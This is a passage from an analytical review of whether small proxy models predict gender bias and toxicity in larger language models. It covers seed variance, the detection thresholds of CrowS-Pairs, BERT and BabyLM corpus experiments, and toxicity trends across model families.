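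A general preference for "she" would probably raise the CrowS-Pairs score. In about 87% of the pairs in the extended version of the full test, the stereotyped sentence is about the disadvantaged group. If that is also true of most gender pairs, a preference for "she" should make the stereotyped sentences more probable. The score fell instead, which is some evidence that the retraining weakened the stereotypes themselves. The evidence isn't strong, because many pairs differ in a name or a noun rather than a pronoun.

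Biderman and colleagues suggested explanations for the role of model size but did not test them. For CrowS-Pairs, they suggested that larger models learn the correlations in their corpus better and so absorb its biases more firmly. For WinoBias, they suggested that larger models show less stereotyped bias because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. These explanations predict opposite effects of size on bias, so they are hard to combine into a forecast for a frontier model.

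The experiment's main weakness is that it has only one run per condition. If the pronouns had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, a given test would still show a fall at all four sizes one time in 16. The second test makes chance a less likely explanation, but not 16 times less likely, because it used the same models. The researchers themselves noticed that the CrowS-Pairs score moved up and down during training, and they left open whether the model's bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

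### Ten seeds at each size

Two years later, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how much the scores vary when the data stay the same. They trained nine more versions of Pythia at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters), which made ten seeds per size and 50 runs in all. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and how the training code shuffled and packed the documents.

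They followed three gender scores through training: the CrowS-Pairs score, a grammar test of whether the model matches words to the gender of the person they refer to, and a simple co-occurrence test of how often the model prefers a male word such as "he" to a female one.

The models began to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000 (roughly 0.2B to 2B tokens). At about the same time, they suddenly developed a strong preference for male words, and their CrowS-Pairs score also rose, but less sharply. All of this happened in the first 1% of training. The pronoun experiment changed only the last 7% or 21% of training, so it tested whether later text can alter a bias that the model already has. A data ablation normally trains each model from scratch on its own corpus, so the corpus can affect the bias as it forms, and that effect could be larger or smaller than the one in the pronoun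 experiment.

Van der Wal and colleagues report large variance in the bias scores between seeds, which they plot as the range covered by the middle half of the seeds. Accuracy on ordinary question-answering tests was much steadier, so a developer can't apply the noise floor for accuracy to bias.

They believe the spread comes more from unreliable tests, with too few items and poorly written ones, than from real differences in bias between the models. This is plausible, but they did not test it. If the test is unreliable, a developer needs more and better sentence pairs. But if some seeds really do produce more biased models, the developer needs more seeds, because comparing two single runs would be misleading even with a perfect test.

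A researcher could help settle the question with the existing models by splitting the gender pairs at random into two halves and scoring all ten seeds on each. If some seeds are really more biased than others, seeds that score high on one half should tend to score high on the other. If the spread is due to unreliable items, the two sets of scores should be nearly unrelated.

Some of the variation in accuracy came from training runs that went wrong. At 410M, the loss spiked in two of the ten seeds, and both finished with unusually poor accuracy. If one run in five fails like this, a comparison of two single runs has a 36% chance of including at least one bad run. A developer who watches the loss will probably notice and start again. But there were no such outliers at smaller sizes, so a developer could not have foreseen the problem from a trial at 160M.

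Even seeds with similar accuracy often gave different answers to the same questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that two models always give the same answer, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. No kappa was reported for the gender pairs, but 0.5 is a reasonable guess for working out what CrowS-Pairs can detect.

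### The smallest difference CrowS-Pairs can detect

The version of the test that Biderman and colleagues used comes from Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022), in *French CrowS-Pairs*, who revised the English sentences and added new ones. It has 321 gender pairs, about 60 of them based on stereotypes that French volunteers submitted. If a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in a share p of n pairs, then

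Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p near 0.5 and n = 321, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. If two models answered separate samples of sentences, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or 3.9 points. A developer who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need a difference of 1.96 standard errors, which is 7.7 points, or about 25 pairs. Without the French additions, the test has about 260 gender pairs, and the threshold rises to 8.6 points.

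That is a very high threshold for this test. Névéol and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used masked models, each preferred the stereotyped sentence in 58.4% of the English gender pairs. Removing that preference completely would lower the score by 8.4 points, barely more than the threshold. A corpus that halved the bias would lower the score by 4.2 points, and the test would usually fail to detect the change.

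A real effect of 7.7 points would pass the threshold only about half the time, because chance would push the measured difference below the threshold as often as above it. A real effect would have to be about 11 points to pass four times out of five.

Both models answer the same 321 items, which lowers the threshold. Many items give the same result for both models, and those items add nothing to the difference or to its uncertainty. If the models disagree on a share d of the items but have no real difference in bias, the standard error of the difference is approximately √(d / n).

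| Items on which the models disagree | Standard error of the difference | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as for two unrelated models) | 3.9 points | 7.7 points |
| 25% | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 10% | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 5% | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |

If each model prefers the stereotyped sentence about half the time, a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to the 25% row. Two such models would disagree on about 80 of the 321 pairs. To be shown more biased, one model would have to prefer the stereotyped sentence in at least 49 of those 80 pairs.

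**Seeds.** The formula for paired items assumes that disagreements are independent of each other. But a seed may make a model slightly more stereotyped across the board, which would tip many items in the same direction. If this shared shift has a standard deviation of s between runs, the standard error becomes

√(d / n + 2s²)

With 25% disagreement and an illustrative value of s = 2 points, the standard error is 4.0 points and the threshold is 7.8. Variation between seeds would then cancel the whole benefit of pairing.

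The same arithmetic can be used to check van der Wal and colleagues' interpretation. With 25% disagreement and no shared shift, scores from single runs should still have a standard deviation of about 2 points, only because different items change in different runs. The middle half of the seeds should span about 2.7 points. A much wider spread would suggest that some of the models really are more biased than others.

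### How the pronoun effect compares

In their discussion, Biderman and colleagues call the fall on CrowS-Pairs clear but don't give its size in points. Their design should detect smaller effects than a comparison of two unrelated seeds, because the two models in each pair shared most of their training. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's earlier answers with its final ones and found that the answers have largely settled by the stage at which the pair's training diverges. If changing the pronouns had no effect, the two models might disagree on 10% of items rather than 25%, which would make a fall of 3.5 points detectable.

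On that assumption, a fall from 58% to 50% in a large model would be convincing. The smaller models started closer to 50%, so they had less room to fall. A fall from 53% to 51% at 70M would be well within the noise, and the evidence for an effect at that size would be mostly that scores fell at the other sizes too.

Showing that the effect grows with model size is even harder, because it requires comparing two differences, each with its own error. Assuming 10% disagreement and independent errors, the effect at 6.9B would have to exceed the effect at 1.4B by about 4.9 points. The growth on CrowS-Pairs is therefore less certain than the direction of the effect, though the change of sign on WinoBias gives the growth some support.

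Anyone can now check part of this, because EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia models, has released both the ordinary 1.4B model and a version retrained on its last 21B tokens. Testing both on the 321 pairs would show the size of the fall and how many items the models disagree on. This would require no new training, but it would cover only one run of each model.

Replacing every masculine pronoun in 21B tokens is a huge change. A developer comparing two plausible corpora should expect a smaller effect on gender bias, which would be harder to detect. To detect a 2-point difference with 25% disagreement, a test would need about 2,400 gender pairs, more than seven times as many as CrowS-Pairs has, even without any shared shift between seeds. Alternatively, the developer could train ten seeds per corpus. With a shared shift of 2 points, this would lower the threshold on the existing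 test from 7.8 points to about 2.5, but it would require training twenty models instead of two, which removes much of the reason for using proxies.

Pythia also offers a more realistic pair of corpora. Biderman and colleagues trained all eight sizes, from 70M to 12B, on the full Pile and again on a version with near-duplicate documents removed, and developers do face the choice of whether to remove duplicates. Comparing the stereotype scores would show whether the corpus effect has the same direction at all eight sizes. But with only one run per size on each corpus, the differences would most likely be too small to distinguish from noise.

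### Faults in the sentences

More seeds and more pairs won't help if the pairs don't measure bias. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four bias tests, including CrowS-Pairs, and found faults in how the tests' sentences expressed stereotypes. nyu-mll now warns that, because of these faults, CrowS-Pairs may not be a good indicator of social bias in language models.

Névéol and colleagues found many of the same faults while translating the test into French. In 64 pairs, the two sentences differed in meaning as well as in the group they named. In one, women "always get into situations" and men "don't always get into situations", so the model's preference may depend on the negation. Another 64 pairs mixed two types of bias, as in a sentence that contrasts "poor" with "white". A further 22 changed the wording unnecessarily, for example by using "pretending" in one sentence and "acting"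 in the other. Together, these pairs made up about 10% of the original test.

Névéol and colleagues rewrote these pairs in English as well as in French, and Biderman and colleagues chose their version. The repairs made little difference to the English scores, even after sentences that were untranslatable or too closely tied to American culture were also removed. This suggests that the faulty pairs had little effect on the level of the score, at least for the masked models tested. A few dozen faulty pairs could still matter in comparisons between corpora, because the whole difference may come down to 20 or 30 pairs.

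The revision also left a more basic problem. Névéol and colleagues asked volunteers to say what type of bias each translated sentence expressed, and only half of their 2,599 judgments exactly matched the original label. In 18% of the judgments, the volunteer saw no relevant bias at all. One example was a sentence about a woman called Marie who shrieks at a spider. It fits a stereotype about women, but it could also just describe Marie. Névéol and colleagues argue that preferring such sentences is evidence of bias only when the preference is consistent over many of them. That is a fair defense of the test, but only if the test has enough sentences.

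Different tests of gender stereotypes can also give inconsistent results for the same models. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared CrowS-Pairs with StereoSet, another widely used test, and argue that each captures only part of gender stereotyping. A ranking of corpora on one test may therefore not hold on another, even at the same model size. If the ranking changes between a small model scored on one test and a large model scored on another, a developer can't attribute the change to size. The pronoun experiment avoids this problem because it used the same two tests at all four sizes. The two tests also agreed on the direction of the effect, which is better evidence than either score alone.

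## Bias in BERT models trained on different corpora at different sizes

The Pythia experiment made one artificial change to a single corpus, but a developer usually has to choose between two collections of ordinary text. The bias experiment closest to that choice used BERT, a kind of language model from 2018 that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. BERT can't easily write text, but developers still use it to classify and search documents. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) count 90 million downloads of its standard version in March 2025.

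Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained twelve BERT models, covering four sizes (11M, 29M, 42M and 110M parameters) on each of three corpora. The corpora were English Wikipedia, the English part of CC-100 (a large scrape of web pages), and a mix that alternated batches from the two. They trained every model for 8,000 steps and used the same text for all four sizes on each corpus.

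The experiment shows that whether Wikipedia or CC-100 is the better choice depends on the kind of bias and the size of the model. A safety team would probably expect Wikipedia to be better, because volunteers edit and moderate it, while nobody moderates CC-100 as a whole.

### Wikipedia against the web

The gender measure uses sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "___ is a nurse", for 28 occupations. For each occupation, the score is

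Gap = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Here p is the probability of the pronoun when the sentence names the occupation, and π is its probability when the occupation is also blank. Dividing p by π removes the model's general preference for one pronoun. Suppose a model gives "she" 0.6 and "he" 0.2 when the sentence names a nurse, but 0.2 and 0.5 when the occupation is blank. The gap is log 3 − log 0.4, or about 2.0, so the word "nurse" makes "she" about 7.5 times as likely relative to "he". Ali and colleagues compared absolute gaps, so a model that firmly associated nursing with men would score as badly as one that associated it equally firmly with women.

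As the models grew, the typical gap rose slightly on Wikipedia, seemed to fall on CC-100, and showed no consistent trend on the mixture. Wikipedia's score therefore got worse relative to CC-100's. If Wikipedia already had the larger gap at 11M, the difference between the corpora widened; if CC-100 did, the difference shrank and may have reversed. Either way, a developer who assumed the 11M difference would hold at 110M would have been too optimistic about Wikipedia.

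Ali and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's many biographies of men may explain this. They did find masculine pronouns near occupations more often in Wikipedia than in CC-100. But dividing by π in the formula should mostly cancel a general surplus of "he", so the explanation depends on stereotypes about particular occupations. The counts for those are mixed, with "professor" more masculine in Wikipedia but "nurse" more feminine in CC-100.

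Their other measure covers about 50 identity groups, including Muslim, elderly and gay people. The model completes sentences such as "Muslim people are ___", and a sentiment classifier rates the 20 most likely completions. The score is the average negative sentiment, which the researchers use as a proxy for toxicity. It generally rose with model size on all three corpora. The Wikipedia models scored best, and the CC-100 models scored worst, often completing the sentences with words such as "stupid" or "insane".

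Training on Wikipedia made the larger models' completions less hostile and, judging by the trends, their gender stereotypes stronger. A developer who cares about both faces a trade-off that was harder to see in the smaller models.

### The smallest model

Ali and colleagues also measured negative sentiment every 900 steps during training. The models trained on CC-100 scored higher than those trained on Wikipedia, except for the 11M model.

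A developer who had trained only the 11M models would therefore have needed luck to choose the right corpus. The scores would have given no reason to avoid CC-100, and might even have favored it, although it produced more hostile completions at 29M, 42M and 110M. The 11M scores failed to predict the order at 110M even though the larger model has less than ten times as many parameters. A 29M proxy would have been enough to get the order right.

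The most likely explanation is that the smallest model had learned too little about the identity groups to reflect how each corpus describes them. The researchers also ran their sentiment classifier on the training text and found that, for almost every group, sentences mentioning the group were more negative in CC-100 than in Wikipedia. In this case, running the classifier on the corpora predicted the larger models' ranking better than training the smallest model did. The results from the gender counts were less clear.

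Chance could also explain the exception, because Ali and colleagues trained each model once and BERT runs can vary widely. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained a standard-size BERT 25 times on the same text with different random seeds, then measured how closely each model's gender associations for 60 occupations followed employment statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds, although the models' accuracy on the same sentences varied by only about a percentage point.

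Sellam and colleagues then gave each model 50,000 more training steps on text with randomly swapped gender pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and the new range was roughly 0.0 to 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the old and new ranges imply standard deviations of about 0.15 and 0.10. A developer who compared one ordinary model with one rebalanced model from a different seed would rank them in the wrong order about one time in five, even though the effect is real and fairly large. Comparing each model with its own retrained copy, as in the Pythia experiment, is much more reliable, but a normal data ablation doesn't allow this.

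These figures come from a different test, so they don't show how much Ali and colleagues' scores vary by chance. But they are a reason to doubt the slight trends in gender bias. The sentiment ranking is more reliable because it held at three model sizes, and the researchers averaged each score over many prompts and groups.

### After fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune BERT for a task before they use it. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned all twelve models to detect toxic comments, using synthetic sentences that combine the identity terms with toxic and harmless phrases. They measured the false positive rate for each group:

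False positive rate = harmless sentences marked as toxic / all harmless sentences

A high false positive rate for one group means that a moderation system would delete innocent comments about that group. The median rate and the spread between groups both fell as the models grew, whichever corpus they had trained on. The gender trends had run in opposite directions on Wikipedia and CC-100, but no such difference was visible here. The rates for "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" were unusually high at every size and on every corpus.

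This fits an earlier paper, *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether biases from a model's first stage of training carry over into its behavior after fine-tuning. According to Ali and colleagues, the paper found that the fine-tuning data explained the later disparities better than those initial biases did. A developer who picked a corpus based on the base model's bias score could then see little benefit in the finished classifier.

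The fall in false positive rates with model size does not necessarily show that larger models are less biased. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes of every kind, so its false positive rate can fall for all groups without any change in how it treats one group relative to another. The fine-tuning and test sentences also came from the same set of templates, which makes the task easier than moderating real comments. Finally, the models tested were toxicity classifiers, which are very different from assistants that have been through post-training.

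### Fewer errors, but a larger share of stereotyped ones

Bias therefore rose with size on some of Ali and colleagues' measures and fell on others. Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, found a similar split within gender bias alone. They tested already trained models of different sizes from three families: RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are successors to BERT, and T5, which also learned by filling gaps in text. They did not compare training corpora, so their results show how the level of bias varies with size but not how the choice of corpus affects it.

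One of their tests used the fill-in sentence "___ worked as a nurse". They scored it much like the gender measure above, but counted only associations in the stereotyped direction as bias. Larger models had higher average scores. The share of occupations with a stereotyped preference rose with size in T5 and was equal in the two RoBERTa models.

The other test, Winogender, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. In one pair, an engineer tells a client that "she" or "he" will need more time to finish the project. The pronoun refers to the engineer in both versions, so a model that changes its answer has made a gender error. Larger models made fewer gender errors and fewer errors overall.

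To reconcile the two results, Tal and colleagues looked at which errors remained. A gender error is stereotyped if the model fails only on the version that goes against the stereotype, such as the female engineer. These are the shares of all errors for the smallest and largest model in each family:

| Model | Stereotyped gender errors | Opposite gender errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, smallest | 17% | 3% |
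| DeBERTa, largest | 41% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, smallest | 11% | 6% |
| RoBERTa, largest | 21% | 1% |
| T5, smallest | 9% | 7% |
| T5, largest | 16% | 1% |

Stereotyped errors can make up a larger share of a model's errors without becoming more numerous. Suppose the smallest DeBERTa makes 100 errors and the largest makes 30 (invented totals). Stereotyped errors then fall from 17 to about 12. If the largest model instead makes 45 errors, stereotyped errors rise from 17 to about 18, even though gender errors of both kinds combined fall from 20 to 18. The count matters to users, who meet the errors one by one, and developers can use the share to see what is causing the remaining errors.

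The fill-in result is consistent with this because the two tests give the model different amounts of information. The sentence "___ worked as a nurse" doesn't determine the pronoun, so the model can only use the association between nurses and women, which larger models have learned more thoroughly. The Winogender sentence has a right answer that follows from its meaning. A larger model can have a stronger association and still rely on it less often, because it can work out the answer from the meaning in more sentences.

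A developer who tracks a single bias score can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models, depending on the score. This also affects the choice of corpus. If corpus A produces a model that understands text better than corpus B's but has also learned more stereotypes, A could look worse on fill-in sentences and better on Winogender. Even if both rankings held perfectly from small models to large ones, the developer would still have to decide which matters more for the product. Winogender errors seem closer to the harm that a system answering questions about documents could cause, while fill-in sentences are more relevant to a system that invents characters or writes job adverts.

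Weller and colleagues trained models of 17M to 1B parameters and found the standard Winogender task too hard for most of the small ones, so they asked the models only to predict the pronoun. A developer with similarly small proxies may have to do the same, but can't assume that scores on this easier task predict the errors of a model that can do the full one.

Their suite also helps test whether BERT results apply to models that write text, because it includes a gap-filling model and a text generator at each size, trained on the same data. The larger the text generator, the less often it used male pronouns. The trend was irregular in the gap-filling models, which also chose gender-neutral pronouns more often. Size can therefore affect the two kinds of model differently even when the corpus is identical. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a report on the Gopher text generators, found no consistent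 link between size and gender associations for occupations, unlike the fill-in result of Tal and colleagues. It did find that larger models were more accurate on Winogender.

### The case for a cheap proxy

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) makes the best argument for using small models as proxies for large ones in bias research. BabyLMs are trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have heard, including transcribed speech to children, children's books and subtitles. Trhlik and colleagues asked whether attempts to reduce bias affect BabyLMs and BERT in the same way.

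They picked two BabyLMs with nearly the same design as BERT. LTG-BERT was trained for 1,500 passes over its small corpus and took about as much compute to train as BERT. LTG-Baseline was trained for only 20 passes over the same corpus, which takes just over 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

The researchers applied six debiasing methods to all three models. Two methods remove information about gender or race from a trained model's internal representations. The other four train the model further, for example on text with swapped gender terms or with an added penalty for stereotypes. After applying each method, the researchers recorded the change in a bias score, which averages CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and in a performance score, which combines three tests of grammar and world knowledge.

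The bias scores mostly moved in the same direction in all three models. Removing gender information reduced bias in each of them, but removing racial information reduced it in none. Performance changes varied more. The canonical correlation, which summarizes the agreement, was 0.981 between BERT and LTG-Baseline and 0.796 between BERT and LTG-BERT.

Oddly, the proxy with far less training matched BERT better. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that LTG-BERT had overfitted its small corpus. That may be right, but a developer couldn't have known which proxy to trust without first debiasing BERT.

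### What the 0.981 measures

An ordinary correlation compares one number per method with another. Canonical correlation compares two pairs of numbers, and chooses the weights that make the result as high as possible:

ρ = maximum over a, b of corr(a₁ΔB + a₂ΔP, b₁ΔB′ + b₂ΔP′)

ΔB and ΔP are the changes in bias and performance in BERT, and ΔB′ and ΔP′ are the changes in the proxy. Because the weights can be chosen freely, the canonical correlation can be high by chance when there are few methods. Trhlik and colleagues had eight data points, counting the separate versions for gender and race. If the changes in BERT and the proxy were unrelated and followed a bell curve, eight data points would still give an average canonical correlation of about 0.68. The LTG-BERT figure of 0.796 is weak evidence of any agreement, since chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 29% of the time.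 Chance would produce a value as high as the LTG-Baseline figure of 0.981 less than 1% of the time, so that result almost certainly isn't luck.

But the 0.981 correlation may not show that bias changed similarly in BERT and the proxy. If the changes in performance matched perfectly and the changes in bias were unrelated, the procedure would put all the weight on performance and give a correlation of 1. The finding that bias usually moved in the same direction in each model is therefore better evidence. A high correlation also doesn't show that the changes were similar in size. It would be perfect even if every change in the bias score were three times as large in BERT as in the proxy, such as 6 points rather than 2. Decision accuracy on the bias score alone, across the 28 pairs of methods, would be easier to interpret.

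The composite bias score also hides disagreement between CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which correlated only weakly across the models that Trhlik and colleagues examined. If one score falls by 6 points and the other rises by 2, the composite falls by 2, which looks like a modest improvement even though one score got worse.

Every method behind the 0.981 figure also modified a model that had already finished its main training. LTG-Baseline could therefore predict the effects of those methods very well but still be poor at predicting the effects of choosing a different training corpus, which is what a data ablation tests.

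### Removing toxic text

Trhlik and colleagues went on to train LTG-Baseline on altered corpora. In one experiment, they deleted every sentence that their classifiers marked as toxic or hateful, 3.39% of the corpus. Bias fell markedly and performance fell slightly. As a control, they deleted the same number of non-toxic sentences. Performance fell by about as much, but bias fell less, so the extra reduction in bias seems to come from removing toxic text rather than from shrinking the corpus. They also had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely. This slightly improved performance but barely reduced bias, perhaps because the rewriting introduced the larger model's own biases.

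In another experiment, the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word. This limited the growth of bias during training much more than duplicating random sentences did. They repeated the gender-swapping run with four seeds and got similar curves. They report no repeat runs for the toxicity experiment.

The control runs make these experiments better than most in the field, and they were possible only because the model took little compute to train. Trhlik and colleagues did not train BERT, the target model, on the same altered corpora, so they compared their results with published ones where these existed. For example, rewriting the corpus to vary the gender and race of the people in it reduced bias in LTG-Baseline, as other researchers had found with RoBERTa. This match is encouraging about the direction of one effect. They had no earlier direct test of removing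 toxic text to compare with.

The size of the effect could easily differ in BERT. The classifiers marked 3.12% of sentences in the BabyLM corpus as toxic, compared with 0.95% in the researchers' reconstruction of BERT's corpus, so the same filter would remove about a third as large a share of BERT's text. The BabyLM corpus also has twice as many male terms as female ones, while BERT's has 1.4 times as many, so balancing the genders changes the proxy's corpus more.

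BERT is itself a very small target model. Training it takes about 500 GPU-hours, compared with 30 for a BabyLM. That is about a 17-fold increase, far less than the gap between a 1B proxy and a frontier model. Most of the difference also comes from training on more text for longer, not from using more parameters, so the study hardly tests the effect of model size. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods and then checking those methods on larger models, and they say that gap-filling models can't stand in for text generators. Training BERT once with the toxic sentences and once without them, to check the BabyLM results, would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, not much more than the 700 that the whole study used.

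## Toxicity scores across model sizes

Negative sentiment about identity groups generally rose with model size in Ali and colleagues' BERT models. That result doesn't show how often larger text generators will write abusive text. Four research groups measured this directly between 2021 and 2024 in families of text generators, with models of up to 530B parameters. As model size increased, toxicity stayed flat in one family and rose in two. In the fourth, the trend depended on the prompt.

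These trends concern the level of toxicity, so a developer can't use them to choose a corpus. But two of the groups also compared training data. One trained a 1.4B model on a second corpus, and the other applied the same detoxification methods to models of five sizes.

### Four families of models

DeepMind trained the six models in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) on 300B tokens of MassiveText, a mixture of web pages, books, news and code. The models range from 44M parameters to 280B (Gopher). Without a prompt, they produced text with low toxicity, which did not rise with model size. The average toxicity score was 0.079 at 44M and 0.075 at 280B, compared with 0.098 for the training text.

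With prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the larger models matched the toxicity of the prompt more closely. After a toxic prompt, they wrote more toxic text than the small models did, though it was usually less toxic than the prompt. This increase with model size levelled off near 7.1B parameters. After a prompt that called a politician a racist and a sexist, Gopher continued with more accusations of bigotry. The 44M model wrote a muddled passage about a campaign worker and a football mind, which scored 0.10 for toxicity and was harmless mainly because it had little to do with the prompt.

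Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, tested five models that had all trained on one English corpus. These are their toxicity probabilities, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation:

| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 48% | 88% | 57% |
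| 357M | 49% | 90% | 58% |
| 1.3B | 51% | 90% | 59% |
| 8.3B | 50% | 89% | 59% |
| 530B | 51% | 88% | 59% |

The largest model has about 4,200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its overall score is 2 points higher. The researchers concluded that toxicity comes from the dataset, not model size. The table supports the claim about size, but it can't show how a different corpus would have affected toxicity, because all five models were trained on the same one.

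A year later, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, reported that toxicity increased with size. They gave their models each prompt twice, once as it stood and once after a request to complete the sentence politely and respectfully. The average scores were:

| Model | Plain prompt | With the request for respect |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.106 | 0.081 |
| 13B | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 33B | 0.107 | 0.087 |
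| 65B | 0.128 | 0.141 |

Without a request for respect in the prompt, toxicity scores hardly changed between 7B and 33B, and nearly all of the increase came with the 65B model. Adding the request lowered toxicity in the three smaller models but raised it in the largest. Extrapolating from the three smaller models would have missed both changes. Longer training can't explain the jump between the 33B and 65B models, because both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. But there was only one model of each size, and the 65B model may have come out more toxic than another run would have.

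The clearest increase is in the Pythia models, which Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, tested on 5,000 English prompts:

| Pythia model | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| 70M | 37.5% |
| 160M | 43.0% |
| 410M | 46.7% |
| 1B | 48.7% |
| 1.4B | 48.5% |
| 2.8B | 48.6% |
| 6.9B | 49.7% |
| 12B | 49.3% |

Jain and colleagues place the plateau near 2.8B parameters, but on this measure toxicity had almost stopped rising by 1B. A 1B proxy would have predicted the 12B model's toxicity to within a point, while a 70M proxy's prediction would have been 12 points too low.

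Memorization may partly explain why toxicity scores rise with model size below 1B parameters. Some of the English prompts came from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. Larger models memorize more of their training text, so some of their toxic continuations may be the original endings of those documents. Testing the models on prompts from documents outside their training data would show whether this is the case.

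Jain and colleagues found no conclusive effect of size on toxicity in post-trained models. On prompts in English, German, Spanish and French, the average toxicity of Llama 2-Chat was 0.093 at 7B, 0.076 at 13B and 0.096 at 70B. In Tulu 2, another post-trained family, average toxicity rose slightly with size and then fell. Post-training made a much larger difference than size. The 7B base version of Llama 2 wrote something toxic for 48% of the prompts, and the chat version did so for 0.7%. The predicted toxicity of a large base model is therefore a poor guide to how toxic the finished assistant will be.

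### Why the trends disagree

The four groups used very different procedures:

| Study | Prompts | Continuations per prompt | Choice of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Language Models* | About 10,000 sentence openings | 25, up to 100 tokens | Random, from the likeliest tokens |
| Wang, Ping and colleagues | About 100,000 sentence openings | 25, up to 20 tokens | Random |
| Touvron and colleagues | About 100,000 sentence openings | 1 | Always the likeliest token |
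| Jain and colleagues | 5,000 longer document openings | 10, up to 512 tokens | Random, favoring likely tokens |

Prompt toxicity probably matters a lot, since the Gopher family shows different trends with and without toxic prompts. Without a prompt, a model imitates its corpus as a whole, so its average toxicity should stay near that of the corpus at any size. In the corpus, more abuse often follows toxic text. Small models imitate this pattern badly, so their continuations of toxic prompts drift back toward ordinary text.

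A simplified formula shows how this affects the trend:

Toxicity of continuation = m + k × (toxicity of prompt − m)

Here m is the average toxicity of the model's unprompted text, and k, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the model follows the prompt. Suppose that m is 0.10 at both sizes, and that k is 0.3 for a small model and 0.5 for a large one (invented figures):

| Toxicity of prompt | Small model | Large model |
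|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The large model is more toxic than the small one after toxic prompts and slightly less toxic after very clean ones. Size makes no difference when the prompts have an average toxicity score of 0.10. Both prompt collections were sampled equally from four ranges of toxicity, so they contain a far larger share of toxic text than the ordinary web. They are likely to show an increase in toxicity with model size that everyday prompts might not.

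The choice of measure might explain why Wang, Ping and colleagues found no increase in toxicity with model size, even on toxic prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so it has little room to rise once most prompts produce one. If each continuation from a small model has a 10% chance of being toxic, 93% of prompts will produce at least one toxic continuation. If the chance is 16% in a large model, 99% will. The score would then rise by only 6 points, although the amount of toxic text rose by 60%. In the Pythia models, average toxicity rose by 56% between 70M and 12B parameters, while toxicity probability rose by 31%.

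Touvron and colleagues generated one continuation per prompt, always choosing the most likely token. A model then writes an insult only where an insult is the most likely next step, so the rare toxic outputs that dominate the worst of 25 random continuations mostly disappear. Their score is closer to a measure of typical output, which may change with model size even when the worst output does not.

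The length of a model's output also affects its toxicity score. Jain and colleagues suspect that the smallest model in another family, bloomz-560m, scored well because its completions were short and poor. They averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. A weak proxy model can therefore look safe because it writes little. Comparing two training corpora at the same model size doesn't remove this problem if one corpus teaches the model to write longer answers.

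Comparing models from different families mixes the effect of size with the effect of the training data. Across all the base models that Jain and colleagues tested, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015, although toxicity clearly rose with size within the Pythia family. Touvron and colleagues had already suggested that the relation might hold only within a family, citing earlier work that found no difference in toxicity between Gopher and Chinchilla, a better-performing DeepMind model with a quarter as many parameters.

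### Gopher's comparison of corpora

The Gopher researchers also trained a 1.4B model on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and tested OpenAI's 1.5B version of GPT-2, which had trained on a web collection called WebText. These are the toxicity probabilities of the three models of similar size, with the range across all six MassiveText models for comparison:

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
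|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, C4 | 12% | 37% | 87% |
| 1.4B, MassiveText | 19% | 44% | 91% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, WebText | 42% | 48% | 92% |
| MassiveText, 44M to 280B | 13–20% | 36–44% | 85–91% |

The researchers write that the C4 model was less toxic than every MassiveText model, and that the choice of data probably matters more than size. The first claim is true at 1.4B but slightly too strong for the other sizes. The 44M model matched the C4 model on non-toxic prompts and scored 2 points lower on toxic ones, and the 7.1B model scored 1 point lower than the C4 model on non-toxic prompts.

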